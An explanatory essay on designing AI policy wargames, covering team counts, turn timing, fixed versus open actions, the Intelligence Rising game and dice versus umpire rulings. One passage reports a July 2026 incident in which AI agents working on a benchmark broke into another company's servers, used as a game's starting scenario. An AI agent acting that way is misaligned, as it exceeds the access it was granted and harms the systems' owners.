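# Design tradeoffs in AI wargames: actors, length, actions and chance

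## What an AI wargame is and why its design choices compete

An AI wargame is an exercise in which people play the governments, companies and other groups that will shape advanced AI. The players make decisions in an imagined situation, learn the results, and decide again. Armed forces developed the method to train officers and try out plans, which is why it is called a wargame, but the subject need not be war. An AI wargame may be about a race between two companies, a treaty negotiation or an accident inside one laboratory.

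The designer of an AI wargame has a few hours of the players' time and, usually, one person to run the game. More actors, more turns, freer actions and finer detail all take up those hours, so adding more of one leaves less time for the others.

Wargame practitioners define the term differently. American joint military doctrine, as quoted in *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Digital Wargaming in Support of Decision-Making* (2024), describes people who "make decisions and respond to the consequences of those decisions". Peter Perla's definition in *The Art of Wargaming*, a standard introduction to the field, requires that events affect the players' decisions and that those decisions affect events, without any real forces moving. *Mastering the Digital Art of War* (2024) quotes this definition as the best summary of the others. In *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*, Hogan and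 Brennen (2024) drop the military setting and include any decision-making game that is based on reality and has at least one human player. Under their definition, a game played entirely by language models is strictly a simulated wargame, though they do not insist on this distinction. All these definitions involve a loop in which decisions have consequences that shape later decisions. A written forecast lacks this loop because the reader's decisions cannot change the events it describes.

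### One turn, step by step

In one turn of an invented game about the United States and China, four teams, the game's actors, sit at separate tables: the two governments, an American AI company and a Chinese one. The facilitator, who runs the game, reads out the situation. It is early 2029, the American company has a system that does most of its researchers' work, and the turn will cover six months. The teams confer and send envoys to one another's tables for twenty minutes. Then each team writes down two actions without seeing the others' choices.

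Washington tightens its controls on chip exports and offers Beijing mutual inspection of large training runs, the long computations that produce new AI models. Beijing orders its intelligence services to copy the American company's model and pays for new chip factories. The American company hires security staff and asks for a defence contract, while its Chinese rival starts a training run and lobbies for looser rules.

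The facilitator now has eight actions on paper and must decide what comes of them, a step called adjudication. To resolve the theft, she might look up a rule, roll a die, or judge how good the company's security would be. Suppose she rules that the theft succeeds and that the Americans discover it within weeks. The offer of inspections and the news of the theft then reach the public in the same month, and the second turn starts from there.

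After the last turn, the players step out of their roles for the debrief. The leader of the Chinese team may explain that she ordered the theft because she expected the export controls but not the offer, which nobody could have inferred from the outcome. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026), a preprint on how referees rule, reports the view of Stephen Downes-Martin, a specialist in the validity of wargames, that the players' reasoning is more worth keeping than their decisions. Downes-Martin also calls the adjudicator the dominant player, because whoever settles the results controls the reality that everyone else sees. In the invented turn, one ruling about a burglary affected the prospects of an inspection treaty more than anything either government wrote.

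### Three formats and what they cost

The number of such turns a game can hold depends first on its format. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three formats.

A decision game is the shortest of the three formats, at one to two hours, and takes the least time to develop. Participants read a prompt, answer questions about what they would do, and explain their answers to the facilitator. Their decisions usually don't affect what happens next, so there is nothing to adjudicate. When they do, the designer has generally fixed the outcomes in advance, as in a choose-your-own-adventure book. The format works online with little loss in data quality. However, it has little or no loop from decision to consequence, and it barely counts as a wargame under stricter definitions.

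A tabletop exercise takes longer to prepare and play but still fits into one sitting, and one facilitator can often both run and adjudicate it. Domaingue's *Use Matrix Games in Training* allots two to three hours to a matrix game, a tabletop exercise in which each team argues that its action would succeed. Gruetzemacher and his co-authors ran 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game about an AI race, which took almost 200 hours in total, or about four and a half hours each. Hogan and Brennen describe a smaller exercise, HAIWIRE, in which a single team with no opponent draws a random AI incident and a series of complications and says how it would respond. A small group may finish it in twenty minutes.

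Full-scale wargames last several days and sometimes more than a week. They take months to plan, in some cases more than a year, and they need note-takers, several facilitators and a "white cell", the wargamers' term for people whose only job is adjudication. They model complicated interactions better than shorter formats do. Gruetzemacher and colleagues observe that a game yields more detail when more time goes into planning and playing it, but they do not recommend the longest format for every question. They ask designers to weigh planning time against the fidelity of the simulated world and the fineness of the data. Long planning is a further problem for games about AI because the opening situation may be out of date before anyone plays it.

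### Why the purpose should settle the design

How to weigh these things depends on what the game is for. Elizabeth Bartels, a wargaming researcher at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, divides policy games into four types by purpose. Hogan and Brennen define the same four types by whether the sponsor wants to understand a problem or act on it, and whether research on the problem is young or mature. The invented US–China game would need a quite different design for each type.

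*System exploration* is for the early stage, when people are still trying to understand a problem. The designer wants to learn how experts see it, including connections that nobody has written down, so many actors and open actions are useful. If a player who knows the chip industry asks why there is no Taiwanese team, the designer can record that question as a finding.

In a game of *alternative conditions*, the designer runs the same situation under different circumstances and compares the decisions. For example, half of the groups might begin with the American model already stolen and half with it secure. Everything else has to stay the same, including the facilitator's habits, and there must be enough groups to compare. A short game with few actors and tight rules works well for this, while a sprawling game, which suits system exploration, is close to useless.

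*Innovation* games are used to find options outside the current range, so a fixed list of moves would defeat the purpose because players could only choose among the designer's ideas. *Evaluation* games are used to judge what participants do against a standard. A ministry testing its crisis plan needs a scenario that puts the plan under strain and a description, written beforehand, of a good response. It probably doesn't need a team for every rival company.

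All four types are used to collect data, but many AI wargames exist mainly to teach. Gruetzemacher and colleagues put Intelligence Rising among these. A teaching game can include a dramatic event that would spoil a comparison between groups, as long as the players learn from it.

In War on the Rocks' *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame* (2016), Bartels advises designers to start with the game's purpose and objectives. They should then emphasize the actors and rules that matter to those objectives and remove the rest, so that detail does not overwhelm the players. Schedules and available space also limit the design, and she wants designers to tell the sponsor how each limit affects the results. She warns against trying to answer every question in one big event, and prefers a series of smaller games and studies that each address part of the problem. She would not use wargames at all for some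 questions, especially those whose answer is a number.

Practitioners seem to agree on priorities. Epstein reports a 2025 study he co-wrote, in which 16 experts considered 40 features of crisis exercises over three rounds and reached consensus on 29. Clear objectives, facilitation and debriefing ranked highest, and the group did not endorse fidelity as essential. The study collected professional opinion and did not measure which exercises work, but it is a reason not to add realism whenever there is room for it.

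### Fixed menus and open actions

How players may act affects playing time more than any other design choice. Hogan and Brennen distinguish quantitative games, in which each player chooses from a fixed set of moves and the rules determine what follows, from qualitative games, in which players describe what they would do in words. Players in a qualitative game may do anything possible in real life, and the moderator judges the result if later events depend on it. In the 1950s, RAND's mathematics division built a quantitative "Cold War Game" and its social science division built a rival qualitative version.

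Suppose the invented game had a fixed menu of actions. Beijing's team would have a "steal a model" card with a cost and a stated chance of success, and the facilitator could resolve it in well under a minute. Groups playing a month apart would face the same odds. But Washington could offer mutual inspections only if the designer had thought of them. If players can propose any action, Washington can always make the offer, but the facilitator then has to decide on the spot what inspectors could see, whether Congress would object and how soon the first visit could take place.

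With a menu, the designer therefore does less work on the day of the game and more in the months before it, anticipating the moves and deciding their effects. Many games combine fixed options with free-form play. Hogan and Brennen point out that players in the board game Diplomacy can negotiate freely but can move their pieces only in the ways the rules specify.

### The time budget

A simple formula shows how the choices pull against one another. In each turn the players need time to discuss, and the facilitator needs time to resolve every action of every team:

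playing time = turns × (discussion + teams × actions per team × minutes to resolve one action)

In an illustrative game with six turns, the four teams above each take two actions per turn, each action takes three minutes to resolve, and discussion takes twenty minutes per turn. Adjudication then takes 4 × 2 × 3 = 24 minutes a turn, the whole turn takes 44, and the game lasts 4 hours 24 minutes, not counting the briefing and debrief. The table changes one or two of these figures at a time.

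| Design | Minutes per turn | Playing time |
|---|---|---|
| Four teams, as above | 44 | 4 h 24 min |
| Eight teams | 68 | 6 h 48 min |
| Four teams, six minutes to resolve an action | 68 | 6 h 48 min |
| Four teams, twelve turns | 44 | 8 h 48 min |
| Eight teams, forty minutes of discussion | 88 | 8 h 48 min |
| Eight teams, one minute to resolve an action | 36 | 3 h 36 min |

The time needed to resolve a turn's actions is the number of teams multiplied by the actions per team and the minutes per action, so doubling any of the three doubles it. In the four-team game, allowing subtler actions that take six minutes each to judge adds as much time as bringing in four more teams. With eight teams, resolving actions takes 48 minutes a turn, or 4 hours 48 minutes over six turns. That is longer than the whole four-team game with its discussion, so cutting discussion would not bring the eight-team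 game back to that length.

The second row of the table also understates the time a larger game needs. Four teams form six pairs that may want to negotiate, while eight teams form 28. If each pair gets five minutes alone and separate pairs meet at the same time, four teams need three rounds of meetings, or 15 minutes, and eight teams need seven rounds, or 35 minutes. Adding five minutes for each team to confer by itself brings the discussion to 20 minutes for four teams and 40 for eight, and the playing time doubles to 8 hours 48 minutes. If the designer keeps the discussion at 20 minutes with eight teams, most pairs have no time to meet, and an observer may mistake a shortage of time for a lack of interest in cooperation.

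One way to fit an eight-team game into the original 4 hours 24 minutes is to play only three turns, at 68 minutes each. At six months a turn, the story then covers a year and a half instead of three years. The designer can make each turn cover a year instead, but a two-week crisis would then begin and end within a single ruling. Another option, shown in the last row of the table, is to use a menu of actions and a rulebook, which cut the time to resolve an action to a minute. Eight teams then finish sooner than four did with open actions.

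Extra adjudicators also help, since two people can resolve two actions at once. But their rulings must be consistent, because the theft and the inspection offer happen in the same world. Large games that do this need more staff and preparation.

### How fast the possible games multiply

The time budget measures how long a game takes to play, but not how much of the game any one group will see. *AI and Wargaming* (Goodman, Risi and Lucas, 2020), a study for the research laboratory of the British defence ministry, describes games by their action space, the set of actions open to a player at a given move, and by the number of decisions a player makes from start to finish. It multiplies the two to get "a rough gauge of complexity". A game in which a player picks one of 10 options in each of six turns scores 60.

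The gauge is rough because it treats variety and length alike. Doubling the menu to 20 options raises the score to 120, and so does doubling the length to twelve turns. But the longer game adds far more possible paths. For one player, ten options over six turns give 10⁶, or a million, paths. Doubling the options raises that to 64 million, while doubling the turns raises it to a trillion. More players also multiply the possibilities. Four teams with 10 options each can combine their choices in 10,000 ways in a single turn.

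Chance further increases the number of paths because in a stochastic game, unlike a deterministic one, the same action in the same situation can have several results. If each of the 10 options can succeed or fail, a turn has 20 possible results, and the million paths become 64 million, even though the player still has only 10 options per turn.

Human players will explore very few of the ways a wargame might unfold. According to Goodman and colleagues, the number of runs of a wargame with human players is usually in the low single digits. Language models can replay a game far more often, but then no people take part. A designer with three runs cannot sample the possibilities and has to decide beforehand which of them are most worth the players' time.

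The gauge gives no figure for open actions, since nobody can count the things a person might propose. The game is limited instead by the number of actions a team may take and the time the facilitator has to judge them. Such a limit need not make the game less realistic. Goodman and colleagues contrast two commercial wargames. In one, a player can give an order every second for two or three hours. In the other, Flashpoint Campaigns, the player gives orders at a handful of points and then watches 15 to 30 minutes of simulated battle without being able to intervene, because its makers wanted to reproduce the constraints on a real commander. Governments cannot attend to everything either, and the rule of two policy actions a turn in the first structured version of Intelligence Rising made players choose what to attend to.

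### Whether AI games are too speculative

All of this assumes that there are known facts for the game to match. The designer of a tank battle can look up a gun's range, but there are no comparable data on how quickly an AI system that does research would improve its successor, or on how a government would respond when it learned of the improvement.

*Wargaming AGI development* (Blough, 2022), a post on the forum LessWrong, proposed wargames about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. A commenter objected that the subject was too speculative and that military games seemed much better grounded. The commenter granted that one could run many scenarios under different assumptions, but said it seemed extremely hard to design them to produce anything useful.

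Blough granted the premise, replying that a game built on a good military model has some predictive power but an AGI game would have none at this stage. It would produce plausible, concrete situations that people could compare with their own views of the future. He had been reading long debates among AI safety researchers who kept asking one another for concrete cases but mostly discussed one factor at a time for clarity. A game makes several factors operate together, and everyone at the table has seen the same events, so the argument afterwards should go faster.

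AI wargames differ less from military games than the objection implies. Bartels argued in War on the Rocks that no wargame can be validated the way a physical model can, because human decisions depend on context, personality and experience, and because games about the future often involve weapons and opponents for which no data exist. She would use wargames to learn rather than to prove things. The Hoover Institution, a research institute at Stanford University that keeps an archive of wargames, likewise says that games can explain how and why an outcome came about but do not predict what will happen in a crisis.

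*Wargaming AGI Development* gives a good example of how a wargame can help explain a decision, from a war college course on the Peloponnesian War. Four of the five student teams playing Athens attacked Syracuse, although they all knew that the real attack had ended in disaster. All four said they attacked because Persia was threatening the grain supply from the Black Sea and there was wheat near Syracuse. The result is worthless as a forecast, but it showed the instructor why sensible people might make that choice, which he had not learned from the books.

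The post also describes a game that shows a limit of Blough's defence. Student teams playing a future great-power war could invest in about 75 advantages, and the American team spent much of its budget on a failed attempt to get quantum computing because the benefits were so large. When a commenter asked what those benefits were, Blough did not know. He guessed that they were a few bonuses, such as a 25 per cent better chance of breaking into a rival's communications, and said that they would reflect the game's assumptions. Whether the American team was foolish or just unlucky therefore depends on figures that somebody made up beforehand. An AI wargame contains many such figures, or relies on a facilitator's unwritten equivalents.

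So the objection is stronger against some purposes than others. Experts who disagree with a ruling in a system exploration game will explain why, and the designer runs the game to collect such explanations. An innovation game can produce a good idea even if its picture of AI progress is wrong. The objection is more serious for a game that compares alternative conditions, since an arbitrary assumption may help one condition and hurt the other. It is most serious for an evaluation that passes or fails a government's plan. Designers of these last two kinds of game should at least publish their assumptions and vary the ones that matter.

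Real events since 2022 have given wargame designers some more facts to work from. The exercise that Epstein used to study adjudication starts from a real incident in July 2026, in which AI agents working on an OpenAI benchmark broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Over six monthly turns, seven roles, including the lab, its investigators, a regulator and the next generation of agents, dispute what the evidence proves. The opening position is documented, but the adjudicator still has to decide what each role's actions would lead to.

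## Intelligence Rising and its move from open role play to four teams

Intelligence Rising is usually played by four teams, representing the US government, the Chinese government and two technology companies. The first version had almost no rules. The designers added some because they could not compare the stories the open game produced, but each added rule left something out.

### The free-form game

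In 2017 Shahar Avin, a researcher at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, visited the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and took part in a three-person role play about the future of AI. It "did not end well", according to CSER's page *Intelligence Rising*. Avin then spent two years developing the exercise with James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) reports that they tried it at more than 30 events, with between 3 and 70 participants.

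Players usually chose their own roles, which included presidents, generals, diplomats, executives of robotics and weapons companies, academics, campaigners, and officials of the European Union and the United Nations. They could attempt anything they had the time and imagination for, such as breaking up a technology company or luring researchers to another country. The designers wanted actions to be realistic but not timid. Their rule of thumb was that one in ten actions should be one the player thought the real actor had only a 10 per cent chance of taking.

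A game lasted four to eight turns of one or two years each, so its story could cover 4 to 16 years. Each turn, the players negotiated, took private and public actions, and heard from the facilitator how the world had changed. The facilitator sometimes used a random number generator but otherwise relied on his own understanding of AI and politics. Before some games he met each player for 15 to 30 minutes to work out their role, which would take two to four hours for eight players.

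In one game in Cambridge, three players led the United States, China and the European Union. By 2035 unemployment had reached 17.1 per cent, but most people were content because they received a basic income and other support. AGI existed, and sources' confidence in its safety ranged from 25 to 75 per cent. China was preparing to build a small city on Mars. Such an ending gives players plenty to discuss, but nobody can say whether unemployment rose because of the three leaders' decisions, the lack of players representing companies, or the facilitator's views on economics.

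Avin and colleagues found that this variety made patterns hard to identify. They list 21 topics that came up, including espionage, religion and social robots, and a single game often touched on five or more. There are 20,349 ways to pick five topics out of 21, and the roles, starting year and number of turns also varied. Thirty such games can show a designer what might come up, which is the purpose of system exploration, but not which events usually lead to which others.

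### Four teams, a technology tree and two actions

In September 2019 the designers and several collaborators spent five days in Oxford turning the role play into a structured tabletop game. They wanted to see how relations between the United States and China affect the AI that gets built, how companies weigh risky basic research against products that make money, and when people decide to keep research secret. They chose eight characters to fit these questions and divided them into four teams of two. Each country's team consisted of its president and defence minister, and each company's team consisted of its chief executive and the head of its AI laboratory. The companies were Alphabet (Google's parent) and Tencent.

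Research now followed a technology tree, a chart in which players must develop earlier technologies before attempting later ones. Each technology also makes certain products and capabilities available. Facilitators no longer had to improvise the course of AI progress, and every group started with the same possibilities.

A team needs researchers, which the game calls "talent", to move along the tree. Talent is scarce, and each turn a team divides it between researching new technologies and developing products and capabilities. The team rolls one die for each unit of talent on a project. It can also hire talent or lure it from rivals. The designers had watched leading researchers gather at DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory, where their breakthroughs attracted others, and they wanted players to compete under similar conditions.

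Everything else a team does counts as a policy action, which the players describe in their own words. Each team may take only two of these per turn, so a government that uses them on a trade dispute and a military exercise cannot also regulate a company that turn. The facilitator judges the results using four numbers for each team: its military ("hard"), persuasive ("soft") and cyber power, and its budget. Another number, "world chaos", measures global instability, including the side effects of AI.

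The structured game therefore combines a menu for research with open actions for policy. The facilitator has to judge at most eight policy actions a turn, however many people play. According to CSER, the added structure makes runs more consistent, lets a wider range of people take part fully, and reduces the expertise a facilitator needs.

### One turn of the online version

The designers held a second workshop in February 2020 and moved the game online when the pandemic began. *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a slide deck for players of the online version, describes four to six rounds of about 30 minutes each. In the first round, teams have ten minutes to get into character, agree on a strategy and choose their actions. At least one of each team's two actions must be public.

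Suppose Alphabet has developed a general language model, the first technology on its path, which earned it an extra unit of talent. Two more cards are now available: a product that continues text a user has begun, worth a point of budget, and automated propaganda, worth a point of soft power. Alphabet assigns some of its talent to the product and the rest to the next technology. It publicly announces a hiring campaign and uses its secret action to strengthen its computer security.

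Tencent develops the propaganda system and secretly tries to recruit Alphabet's researchers. The Chinese government publicly invites the American government to talks on AI safety and secretly builds up its own cyber power. The American government wants to answer the invitation, draft rules against automated propaganda and help Alphabet keep its staff, but it has only two actions. It accepts the talks and drafts the rules.

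Each team commits to its choices before seeing any other team's. The facilitator then resolves everything at once, rolling dice for uncertain results, and privately tells each team how its secret actions went. He updates the numbers, opens any new cards and describes the state of the world two years later. Alphabet learns that some of its researchers have left but may not learn who took them.

If rulings take up half of a 30-minute round, each of the eight policy actions gets less than two minutes, and the research rolls have to fit in as well. The limit of two actions makes attention scarce and also keeps the facilitator from falling behind.

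### Shortening the menu

Actions chosen from a menu are quick to resolve, but players still have to read the options. When Avin and colleagues tried the first tabletop version, the number of research options grew rapidly as players unlocked new technologies, and many players felt overwhelmed. Some chose at random, some quickly settled on a target that looked good enough, and others aimed for one distant technology. The designers blamed this partly on the rules, but thought it might also reflect a real-world difficulty, especially if AI speeds up AI research and progress remains unpredictable.

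This observation is weak evidence for the second explanation, because a player choosing a card has a few minutes and may know nothing about machine learning, whereas a laboratory has months and a staff of specialists. It is more useful as a warning about offering players too many cards. If they respond by picking at random, their choices reveal little about how anyone weighs research priorities.

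In the online version, the designers reduced the tree to two lanes with four levels. One lane covers AI that models language and the world, and the other covers reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) in increasingly complex environments. Two kinds of transformative AI are at the top. AGI, in this game, means a single system that pursues its own goals. Comprehensive AI services (CAIS) is a large collection of specialized systems that together can do as much as AGI.

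Two lanes are easier to understand, but a breakthrough that fits neither can enter the story only if a player or the facilitator thinks of it. In the early tabletop runs, some players used the open policy actions to propose products that were not on any card and to found new organizations.

The online version also had explicit conditions for winning and losing. A team wins if it safely develops AGI or CAIS, or if one of its four powers stays three points above the next highest for a full turn. Everyone loses if global stability falls to zero or if somebody develops transformative AI without sufficient safety measures. The designers also wrote a set of "concerns", harmful consequences of AI products that players can try to reduce.

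### Forty-three runs and how the facilitators remembered them

Avin, Fox and Gruetzemacher ran this version 43 times between September 2020 and July 2024, at first online and later also in person. Groups usually had 8 to 12 participants, in teams of two or three. Five larger runs, with 20 to 60 participants, took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good and often worry about AI.

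Gruetzemacher and colleagues based their study of these runs on what the three facilitators had learned. After each run, the facilitator was supposed to fill in a form describing the main events and ranking the presence of eleven themes, such as espionage and military threats, but this was done for 17 of the 43 runs. Reports written for clients were also available for about a quarter of the runs.

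Alexander Saeri, the only co-author who had not facilitated the game, gave each of the others a summary of their own forms. Each then listed answers to three questions: what decision-makers need to know about AI in the next ten years, which storylines and behaviours kept recurring, and how running the game had changed their views. Saeri then led a final session in which the facilitators grouped their answers on a virtual board and discussed them.

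The facilitators wrote their lists separately, so none could steer the others at that stage. But all three had been exchanging experiences for years, and the study acknowledges that their reflections are not independent. For 26 of the runs there was no form, so claims about "most games" depend heavily on memories that could be four years old. The facilitators had also handled some questions differently, such as what happens when a government nationalizes a company. The study is best read as the considered impressions of three experienced people.

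It also combines online and in-person runs. The facilitators noticed that people in the same room paid more attention and came up with more creative actions, and that in-person runs were easier to follow. According to the study, these differences did not directly affect the stories that emerged.

### Patterns that the rules helped to produce

Once the teams and technology tree were fixed, the facilitators could identify behaviour that recurred across games. However, some of this behaviour resulted at least partly from the rules or from who was playing.

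| What the facilitators saw | What in the design favours it |
|---|---|
| Companies advanced faster than governments could plan for | The designers made companies race ahead unless governments act early |
| Government policies mostly reacted to existing problems | Ready-made "concerns" follow from AI products, and a response usually costs one of two actions |
| Theft of AI models or research secrets was very common, and victims often found out late | Teams can act in secret, and a team that spends an action on security has one left |
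| In almost every run, at least one team championed AI safety | Most groups came from circles interested in AI strategy and risk |

The first row is the clearest case. Gruetzemacher and his co-authors built the lag into the game because regulators had been slow in the past. They say car regulation took about a hundred years to bring death rates down to their lowest level. Teaching players about this kind of lag is reasonable, and they may remember it better after experiencing it. But because the lag is built into the game, the runs are not evidence that governments will lag.

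A similar problem affects a pattern from the first tabletop runs. In almost all of them, players kept pursuing more advanced AI with every resource they could spare, even when they did not know what it would be good for. According to its slides, the online version requires each team to assign all of its talent every turn, so a team that wants to slow down has to give its researchers other work rather than leave them idle.

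Other patterns are more informative because no rule calls for them. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game*, a news article from March 2025, quotes the study's observation that companies stressed safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally. The facilitator could see this because the game separates what a team promises in negotiations from where it puts its talent. Governments that thought they were losing the race also sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying its system.

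The facilitators saw better endings when states coordinated, and a pause before AGI or CAIS often prevented catastrophe, though they suspected that such caution was less realistic. The rules partly explain why cooperation helped. Everyone loses if one team deploys an unsafe system, so teams benefit from agreements to prevent it. But the rules do not make agreements easy to reach or keep, and the facilitators' accounts of that difficulty are among the more useful parts of the study. For example, a Chinese team might promise to let Western countries build their own transformative AI if China got there first, but the other teams had no obvious way to enforce the promise. The facilitators concluded that rivals would need to inspect one another's most sensitive systems to a degree that states have never accepted.

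### Who was missing from the table

Start-ups are the most serious omission, one that Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge. In their 43 runs, outside start-ups appeared only as shocks that the facilitator introduced, and they played no part in the larger story. Yet the researchers also credit small start-ups with leading the development of the most innovative AI. No player represented a start-up, so other teams could not bargain with one or ask it to sign an agreement.

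The cast also obscured the relationship between a young AI company and the larger one that pays for its computers. OpenAI partnered with Microsoft, and Anthropic with Alphabet and Amazon. In the 2019 game, the head of Alphabet's laboratory could quarrel with the chief executive, but they were on the same team and shared a budget. The laboratory could not take its researchers to another investor unless a player thought of founding a new company.

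The designers have a case for four teams. A few companies and the states that govern them hold most of the power over AI, so adding other actors may make little difference. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that extra actors in the early free-form games rarely changed the outcome, although they would still like to see a full-scale wargame with many more actors. A fifth team would raise the number of policy actions per turn from eight to ten and the number of possible negotiating pairs from six to ten.

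The evidence from the free-form games is weak, though, because the facilitator decided what the extra actors could achieve. If he believed that the United Nations had little influence over AI, the player representing it would have little too. The balance of power also changes over time, so a designer who includes only the most powerful companies of 2019 will miss one that becomes powerful in 2023.

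By 2025 the designers had changed the company teams, which according to Axios now represented firms such as OpenAI or the Chinese start-up DeepSeek. Google or another technology company joined if there were enough players. *agi development role playing game*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a variant of Intelligence Rising for 8 to 20 people, to which players added a team of researchers trying to make AI safe. This team ensures that someone argues for safety, but the designer can no longer learn whether a government or company team would do so unprompted.

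The choice of talent as the scarce resource has similarly become outdated. The study describes computing power as the dominant factor in recent years. Most of the relevant chips come from Taiwan, which had no team. The facilitators had to make assumptions about the supply, including that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC would be producing chips in Arizona by 2026 or 2027. By the time they wrote up the study, they expected this to happen in 2028.

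Avin and colleagues acknowledge a broader limitation in that their players look at AI from positions of power. A worker who loses a job to AI appears in the game as part of an unemployment figure or a fall in stability. Adding a workers' team might not help if it had nothing to bargain with, and the designers suggest that other forms of game could show this perspective.

### Western players in Chinese roles

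Half of the original roles were Chinese, but few of the players seem to have known China well. Of the 43 groups, 28 met in Britain or the United States, six elsewhere in Europe, one in Singapore and eight entirely online. The facilitators noticed that their mostly American and European players were much more comfortable in Western roles than as the Chinese government or a Chinese company. They also doubted whether players who seemed confident in a role portrayed it accurately.

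This matters most for what observers can learn about international agreements. When a Chinese team accepts limits on its research, they see what a few Westerners think Beijing would accept. An expert on China might find the terms absurd, or might know of a concession that nobody at the table considered. The facilitator can correct obvious mistakes, but the three facilitators' fields were the history and philosophy of science, computer science and information systems.

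There is still an argument for using non-experts. Avin and colleagues cite research by Green, Graefe and Armstrong, who asked people to predict decisions in conflicts. Both experts and novices did badly when they only imagined themselves in someone else's position. Groups that acted out the roles and responded to one another predicted the real decisions much more accurately. Interaction may therefore make up for some lack of expertise, but it seems less likely to supply knowledge of Chinese politics that none of the players has.

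Unfamiliarity was a problem in other roles too. In the first tabletop runs, most people knew roughly what an American president does but not what the head of an AI laboratory does. Later, the facilitators found that even American players struggled to switch from playing a president of one party to one of the other. This matters because a change of power in the United States is one of the biggest variables in the game, as Gruetzemacher told Axios. According to CSER, a run often covers 10 to 14 years, long enough for two to four presidential elections.

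### A timeline faster than the designers expected

The designers made AI advance faster in the game than in their own median estimates. Avin and colleagues explained in 2020 that they could not run a realistic role play set in the politics of 2050 or 2100. If AI transformed the world within a decade or so, players could start from governments and rivalries they already knew. A faster story was also more dramatic and engaging, and it suited role play, which the designers consider best for large and uncertain changes. They added that decision-makers would need the preparation if such changes did come within decades.

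They treated the speed as a bias and told players about it in every debrief. They also recognized that the speed could put some people off, and were exploring versions with less dramatic changes that would let players examine AI's nearer-term effects more closely.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues later wrote that, to their chagrin, the sped-up timeline had turned out to be surprisingly accurate. They also considered the 2020 technology tree a reasonable approximation of progress up to 2024, though they were judging their own tree, and only the part of it that real AI had reached by then. The sped-up timeline seems to have been closer to the truth than the designers' sober estimates, which suggests that a designer should not dismiss an assumption as unrealistic just because its purpose is to make the game exciting.

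The speed of AI progress in the game affects how competent governments appear, even if that speed is accurate. A government gets two policy actions in each two-year round, however quickly technology moves. If AI advanced at half the speed, each government would have twice as many actions between one level of the tree and the next, and would probably look more competent even if its players were no wiser. A game of alternative conditions, played at both speeds, could show how much of the governments' trouble comes from the timeline.

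### Later versions and the evaluation of players

In 2023 the designers added a "policy tree" based on recent research into the governance of the most advanced AI, but they excluded the runs that used it from their study. If it works like the technology tree, it gives players concrete policies to choose from and makes different groups easier to compare. It may also steer players towards ideas that researchers have already proposed. That would be a drawback, since facilitators had complained that government teams in the earlier runs did not innovate enough.

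The free-form game still exists alongside the structured one. CSER lists five versions: an online role play, a tabletop role play, an educational board game, a free-form role play for large groups, and another free-form role play for training AI researchers and senior decision-makers. Open play makes sense for senior people because they bring knowledge that other players would need to get from cards and rules, and a fixed menu of actions might stop them from using it.

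None of this has made the structured game much shorter. Axios reports that it takes four to five hours, or about three in an abbreviated version. Gruetzemacher said he and his colleagues had spent a lot of time trying to shorten it, but "it just doesn't work".

A documentary called *Intelligence Rising*, shown at festivals in 2026, also follows a wargame about AI. The British Council credits that wargame to Marc Warner in its listing for the film (*Intelligence Rising*, 2026). Gruetzemacher and his co-authors do not name him among the contributors to theirs, so the two games may share only a name.

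To evaluate the game, its team surveys participants before and after the game, observes them as they play and collects the facilitator's assessment. On its page, CSER announces publications based on this work, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe a separate study using surveys and interviews. They think a single game can change people's beliefs considerably. Players became more willing to discuss the possibility that AI would transform society, and many became more modest about planning because other teams had upset their plans.

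A survey can test whether beliefs changed in this way, but it is harder to test whether they became more accurate. One of the game's stated purposes is to make transformative AI and its risks feel more plausible, and the designers chose a fast and dramatic timeline partly to hold people's attention. A player who leaves expecting rapid change may have learned something about AI, or may just be influenced by four hours of playing in a world where change was rapid. Evaluators could distinguish the two by asking players afterwards which of the game's assumptions they accept and why, and asking the same questions of a group that had played a slower version.

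## Dice and fixed rules in deciding what happens

A wargame designer decides whether chance affects the result of an action, and whether a written rule or a person sets that result or its odds. These two decisions are easy to confuse. Critics of dice often object to rigid rules rather than to chance, but a facilitator can roll a die without following a rulebook.

### Four ways to settle a result

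Two computer games that Goodman and colleagues examine show the difference between deterministic and stochastic results. In MicroRTS, which researchers use to test AI programs, the rules fix the amount of damage each unit does. In Dota 2, a commercial battle game, the rules set a range within which an attack's damage varies at random.

A facilitator can decide what happens instead of leaving it to dice or fixed rules. In Intelligence Rising, according to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, a die roll settles the American election every two turns, but the facilitator also has to weigh the economy, unrest over unemployment and foreign interference, which affect the result. The facilitator could instead weigh these factors and name the winner without rolling.

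| | Chance affects the result | Chance plays no part |
|---|---|---|
| A rule sets the result or the odds | Research in Intelligence Rising, with one die for each unit of talent | Combat in MicroRTS, with fixed damage |
| A person sets the result or the odds | An American election in Intelligence Rising | An umpire who simply announces who won the battle |

A scripted crisis, which happens whatever the players do, belongs with MicroRTS.

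An umpire who works without dice might rule differently on another day, so a designer who gives up dice for the sake of consistency may still get randomness, but without a record of it. Epstein measured this effect in AI judges. He took 378 actions from nine scripted games and had each judge set, twice, the number that the original roll of a twenty-sided die had to reach. Judges who started from a rulebook figure and could adjust it changed 3 to 6 per cent of the outcomes the second time. Judges who set the figure from scratch changed 14 to 16 per cent, although they had the same information. Epstein's preprint has not been peer reviewed, and human umpires may be more or less consistent than these judges.

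### How Kriegsspiel divided

The argument over whether to rely on rules or umpires goes back to the Prussian army. In 1824 Georg von Reisswitz, a lieutenant in the guard artillery, published rules for a Kriegsspiel (German for "wargame") in which officers commanded troops on a detailed map. Umpires used dice and tables of results to work out the fighting in two-minute steps. *Kriegsspiel dice* (Heinemann, 2024) describes five special dice. One gave equal forces an even chance, and the others covered advantages of up to four to one. A unit in a bad position had to use a less favourable die than the one its numbers called for.

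Reisswitz gave two reasons for using dice. Soldiers' emotions and misjudged distances make the same attack go differently each time. And if similar attacks always had the same result, players would calculate the best plan and never need reserves, whereas he wanted a commander to prepare for failure as well as success.

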